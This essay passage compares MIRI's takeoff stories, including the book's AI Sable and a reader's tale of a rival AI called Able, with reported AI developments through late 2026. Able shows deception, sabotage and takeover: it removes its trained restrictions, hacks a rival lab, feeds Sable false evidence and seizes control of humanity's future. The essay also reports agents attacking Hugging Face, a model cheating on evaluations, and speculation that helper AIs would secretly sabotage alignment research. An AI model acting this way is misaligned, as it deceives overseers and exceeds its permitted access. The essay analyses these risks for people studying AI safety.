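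A short story by a LessWrong reader shows how the book's plot changes when Sable has an equal. Apex, a company that is always second to Galvanic, hears about the coming run and cancels three months of safety work so that it can start its own AI, Able, in time. Able runs on 180,000 GPUs for 48 hours. It removes the restrictions it got from training, breaks into Galvanic's network and discovers that Sable is holding back because it can't yet align a successor. Able doesn't share this worry, because it regards its own growth as learning and not as creating a successor. It feeds Sable false evidence that every successor will fail, so that Sable keeps hesitating. Able then builds nanotechnology and leaves Sable too far behind to catch up.

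The story shows a weakness in the book's timetable. Sable can safely wait three years only if every AI that might overtake it is either just as cautious or sabotaged by Sable. An AI that cares less about preserving its present goals, or wrongly believes that they are safe, has an advantage in a race. With many developers, the least cautious AI could therefore determine how fast events move, which would shorten the slow middle of the book's story and bring it closer to the fast takeoff described in 2008.

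The story is less useful as an argument about jumps because it adds a second jump on the same weekend. Able also cracks practically all computer security and designs its nanomachines in simulation before doing any experiments. In the story's unusual ending, Able cures disease and ageing, sets aside South America and Australia for people, and forbids them to build anything that could compete with it. Humanity survives but has no say in its future, which illustrates that people could lose control without dying out.

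### Whether weaker AIs could do the alignment work

The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. He argues that during this period people would have an enormous amount of AI labour to put into alignment, and a much better idea of what the first superintelligences would be like. He therefore asks whether people can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether people and that AI together can manage the next one, and so on, rather than whether people can align a strong superintelligence directly.

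MacAskill's argument allows for progress that is fast by ordinary standards. His best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at the current rate, and he puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10 to 20 per cent. If developers normally produced a major new model every six months, three to five years of progress would mean six to ten new models in one year, or one every five to nine weeks. Each might be only moderately stronger than the last, but researchers would have very little time to study it. MacAskill wants society to be able to slow this period down.

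Collier took a related point from a review by Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety. If AIs about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security exist for several years before far stronger ones, the stronger ones will arrive in a very different world, where governments may have become alarmed and developers will have tools they lack today. The book's world looks much like the present on the night Sable starts thinking, so readers can't learn much about this possibility from its story. Collier concludes that without a radical discontinuity, MIRI's case may be plausible but can't be certain.

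Bensinger replied that AIs weak enough to be safe would contribute practically nothing to alignment. He expected that an AI would admit it was stumped, work for a long time and visibly get nowhere, or mislead the researchers by being confidently wrong. Or it might understand that helping them was against its interests, and refuse or secretly sabotage the work. He thought real progress required a new understanding of how intelligence works, and that an AI clever enough to achieve that would also be clever enough to notice that its goals differed from ours.

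The missing fifth possibility is an AI that helps. To exclude it, Bensinger has to assume that skill at alignment research comes with the ability and the wish to resist people. Collier doubts that superhuman technical skill and superhuman long-term planning will arrive at the same time, or that either must make an AI seek power. The book's plot gives her some support, because Sable builds specialised AIs that outperform it in one field and obey its orders. If Sable can get obedient help with biology, Galvanic might get some with alignment. A plausible but unproven reply is that alignment research is harder to separate from general intelligence than virus design is, because it requires reasoning about goals, deception and minds.

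Yudkowsky and Soares discuss using AI to help with alignment on pages 189 to 191, which *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* calls the passage that ought to be most controversial. They reject both a weak plan, in which AI only helps people find out whether another AI is aligned, and a strong plan, in which AI does all the alignment work. The weak plan requires much less trust in the AI, because people could check some of the findings themselves. But, as Vaniver observed about current work on reading the insides of neural networks, seeing that an AI has bad intentions doesn't tell anyone how to build one without them.

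Bensinger also warned against relying on smooth progress at all. Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, said in 2022 that he might raise his estimate of a fast one to 50 per cent if he lost his bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he did. Bensinger added that a gradual takeoff would improve humanity's chances only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The lost bet is a fair reason to be unsure about the pace, but the cliff comparison only restates Bensinger's conclusion, because he assumes that both falls are fatal.

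MacAskill answered that if current work is insufficient but not irrelevant, someone still has to show why it must remain insufficient with AI help and more time. A commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that it would be enough. Both demands are reasonable, but they bear on different claims. Being unable to show that the methods will be enough is a good reason to slow down or stop, but the certainty in the book's title requires showing that they must fail. The lack of assurance that the methods will be enough could matter more in deciding whether to build superintelligence, which may be why MIRI's supporters and some of its critics agree on the need for caution while disagreeing about the argument.

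### A different kind of AI could still jump

Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that superintelligence will come from language models. Steven Byrnes expects it to come from a method that nobody has discovered yet and that learns more like the human brain. He therefore thinks something close to MIRI's earlier takeoff story could still happen. Language models might keep improving smoothly for years, but we could infer little from their record about how quickly the new kind of AI would advance.

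Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone else's texts to learn from, using brains that each run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and that a computer running it might need far less hardware than today's models. Early versions would look unimpressive beside the language models of the day. Once researchers had fixed the last few problems, the AI could quickly learn its way to superintelligence without redesigning itself.

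This brings back the sudden jump and the small project from 2008, but not the self-rewriting program. It also weakens Collier's appeal to scaling laws, which describe how one family of systems improves and can't be used to predict what a different family would do. In her first version, as Vaniver quoted it, Collier admitted that years of predictable advances can't rule out a future explosion.

The brain shows that such a method of learning is possible, but not that researchers will find it all at once or that half-working versions will be too weak to attract attention. Christiano's argument about crowded industries applies here too. So many companies are looking for ways to improve their models that a promising method might attract money and imitators well before it was complete. Developers might also add parts of it to language models, which would spread the gain over several generations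 of models. Byrnes's argument requires the method to be nearly worthless until it is nearly finished, and this is the least certain step in his case.

If he is right about that step, the large data centres built for language models could make the jump worse. A commenter under Harms's post imagined a company that trains a language model on a million GPUs and fails to get superintelligence. Progress stalls for a year or more, then somebody works out the brain's method and runs it on the same GPUs. The commenter thought a sudden jump in ability would have to follow. In a second scenario, progress continues until the data centre runs an AI with an IQ of about 200, which people could probably adapt to. That AI then works out the brain's method itself, a leap the commenter thought could plausibly take as little as 24 hours. The commenter didn't claim that human extinction was more likely than not,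 but thought that letting such an AI improve itself would be uniquely dangerous and that people should plan for it. Either leap would also remove much of the benefit of a gradual approach, because developers would have spent years learning to supervise a different kind of AI.

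## How the old and new stories compare with AI development up to late 2026

The most capable AIs of 2026 come from large companies, as in the book, not from small teams like the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts. Training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, Soares says in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus for the company's share sale. At least on spending, Christiano's forecast was better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano expected the industry to invest trillions before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky said his own model practically ruled this out.

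The book deserves little credit for its realistic setting, because Yudkowsky and Soares based it on the AI industry of 2025. Events since then are a better test of the rest of the story.

### The pace of progress

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. The rise sped up around the time companies turned to reasoning models. If that was the cause, people sped up AI by finding a new training method, as Galvanic does. But the best score then kept rising at a steady rate, whereas Sable's first night would put one model far above the trend.

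The steps between leading models vary in size. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The next leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only 2 points in more than three months. These scores fit Bensinger's description of AI progress as a series of steps that look fairly smooth when plotted together.

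*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

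In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold a year and reach a full working year in mid-2028.

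These measurements are less exact than they look. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated its many attempts to cheat. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic argument that test scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better, so a straight line on a graph could hide a leap in what AI can do.

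AI also does worse at ordinary work than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's coding agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. In October they completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. So they have a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that would take a person roughly three hours, compared with about forty hours in METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the tests badly exaggerate what AI can do and that the gap between tests and ordinary work is widening. OpenAI's figures may understate the improvement, though, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks.

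METR's update also found weaknesses. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model on mathematics or programming because a computer can check the answer, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

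So far the record fits a gradual takeoff. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast, because he expected years of ordinary development before the final weeks or hours. But it resembles the smoother rise that he rightly said would count against him "to some degree".

### How long one AI stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score on Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and that the median leader had kept it for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, scores rise about 2 points in seven weeks. That is less than the uncertainty in most individual scores, so many of these leads were too small to measure reliably.

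The count overstates competition between companies, because it appears to include cases where a company's new model overtook one of its own. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from o1-mini, and o3-pro took it from o3. But other evidence also shows several companies close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's choices between two models' answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. A 22-point gap means that people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53 per cent of the time. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

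Since January 2026, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In the book, Sable doesn't release its disease until at least five months after its first night. With a four-month lag, people could have downloaded an AI as capable as Sable before the pandemic began. Sable's three-year wait would therefore require much more sabotage than the book describes, unless the advance behind Sable was unusually hard to copy.

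All this fits Christiano's expectations, and *AI 2027*, better than a story with one leader. However, public scores don't cover models that companies haven't released. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Also, in both the 2008 story and the book, the decisive lead comes from crossing a threshold that real AI may not have reached yet. Close competition below that threshold makes a single winner less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

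### AI at work on AI research

The AI in the 2008 story rewrites itself at once, while Sable refuses to for three years. In real companies, people still direct the research while AI does a growing part of the work. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research, but the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that critics have since used the figure to criticise the company.

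Between August and October, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed researchers and saw unreleased models' scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company is improving its models compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The table adds estimates from Anthropic's own model reports, which Zvi cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also adds an estimate that includes other companies' models, from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

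| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from test scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from test scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement on Anthropic | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

In its September report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, so METR's figure was new information. The figure is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details could show other developers how to go faster too.

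METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the causes add up, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times.

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but both figures could be true. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic found that once Claude wrote most of its code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

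A doubled pace is close to the starting point of the scenario Christiano described in 2021, in which each further doubling takes half as long as the last. In November 2026 Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about this.

Whether the later doublings follow depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI progress as a set of loops. For each step in a loop, it considers the percentage by which one quantity grows when the previous one grows by 1 per cent, then multiplies these numbers together. Suppose a 10 per cent better AI makes research 4 per cent more productive, which makes the next AI 2 per cent better. The product is 0.2, so an initial gain of 10 per cent leads to further gains of 2 per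 cent, 0.4 per cent and so on, totalling 12.5 per cent. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

In September, they roughly calculated that the loops were too weak to keep accelerating progress by themselves, though they were getting stronger. METR's later estimate is consistent with this, since AI could double the pace of progress once without accelerating it further. METR found no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its staff have little confidence in this finding because they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

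Even people with inside access find it hard to tell whether AI has crossed an important threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company told US regulators that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model probably had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that people would be able to argue about every sign of approaching AGI.

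Neither of MIRI's stories fits AI development up to late 2026 well. AI began speeding up AI research earlier than in the book, and it still depends on people much more than in the 2008 story. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's researchers as saying that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. Zvi's *AI #193* lists a claim that Astra can usefully edit a language model's weights, which may be an early sign of the kind of self-improvement in the older story. Sable, the AI in the book, had a harder problem because it had to know what an edit would do to its goals.

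### Which of Sable's features exist

Released models have at most rough counterparts to Sable's three special features. Sable learns from its work and remembers what it learns. Existing assistants can save notes and read them later, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI released Dots, an agent that runs all the time (Zvi, *AI #188*). An AI that keeps notes can continue a long task, but it doesn't become more skilled the way Sable does.

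Leading models also still write out at least some of their reasoning in words. In June, OpenAI gave METR access to the unedited chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers could not have read the model's reasoning if it had been only in vectors. Galvanic gave up the ability to read its model's reasoning to stay competitive.

Parallel work is the closest match. iXBT reports that by mid-October 2026 more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Each day, the agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher, up from 0.5. But the agents are separate workers and don't form one mind smarter than any of them. Real AI is therefore more like Sable in the film, which runs as many copies. There is no public evidence that any company has found anything like the book's parallel scaling law, and progress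 so far can't show whether one will.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an independent investigation in August. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last.

OpenAI did more about its warning than Galvanic does in the book. It paused some training and later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Its researchers spent 77 per cent more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and much of the increase came after the attack. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited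 the incident.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chip-maker Nvidia did not.

These reactions changed development less than they might have. OpenAI soon released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and by mid-November had released GPT-6.2 Astra. On the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company that shuts down a misbehaving AI and then tries "three other clever plans" before seeing more warning signs. They think the company should give up at that point instead of continuing until the signs disappear. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI removed the cause of the earlier failures or only made the failures harder to see.

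Anthropic's behaviour is closer to Galvanic's. METR found the doubled pace in the same months that Amodei was asking for a slowdown. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it won't slow down alone. According to Zvi, its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Its current safety policy also no longer includes an earlier commitment to stop on its own if it couldn't be sure its models were safe. In the book, fear of competitors likewise leads companies to accept an AI whose thoughts they can't read.

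The two companies have since let outsiders see more. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Amodei had published a second essay proposing legislation. Galvanic has nothing comparable, and such evaluators might notice a problem that its staff overlook.

Public warnings on this scale don't fit the 2008 story of a secret project. The book's account fits better, but it underestimates how much a company might do in response. It can still be right about the final stage, because Sable hides its plan from the first morning. That the July agents got caught is only weak evidence of what a more capable AI would let people see.

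### What Soares said in 2026

Soares regards the attacks of 2026 as signs of the danger described in the book. *Against Moloch 38* notes that he wrote about the Hugging Face incident for the *New York Times*. In the interview with Exame, he said that AIs learn tendencies instead of following instructions. Training on hundreds of millions of hard problems rewards whatever helps to solve them, including cheating and gathering resources. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is consistent with this, though cheating on a test is very different from wanting to take over the world.

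He also said that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He did not forecast how fast a takeoff would be, though he doubted that governments have decades to negotiate. Nothing in 2026 directly tested the book's claim that humanity gets only one try, because no AI has yet been strong enough to take over.

He stated the title's claim less categorically than the book does. He compared it to saying that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff, and acknowledged that a tree might catch the bus on the way down. He thinks people should stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. This is close to the position Collier said she would accept, that superintelligence would bring an unacceptably high risk of extinction. He proposed that the United States and China track advanced chips as governments track the material for nuclear weapons.
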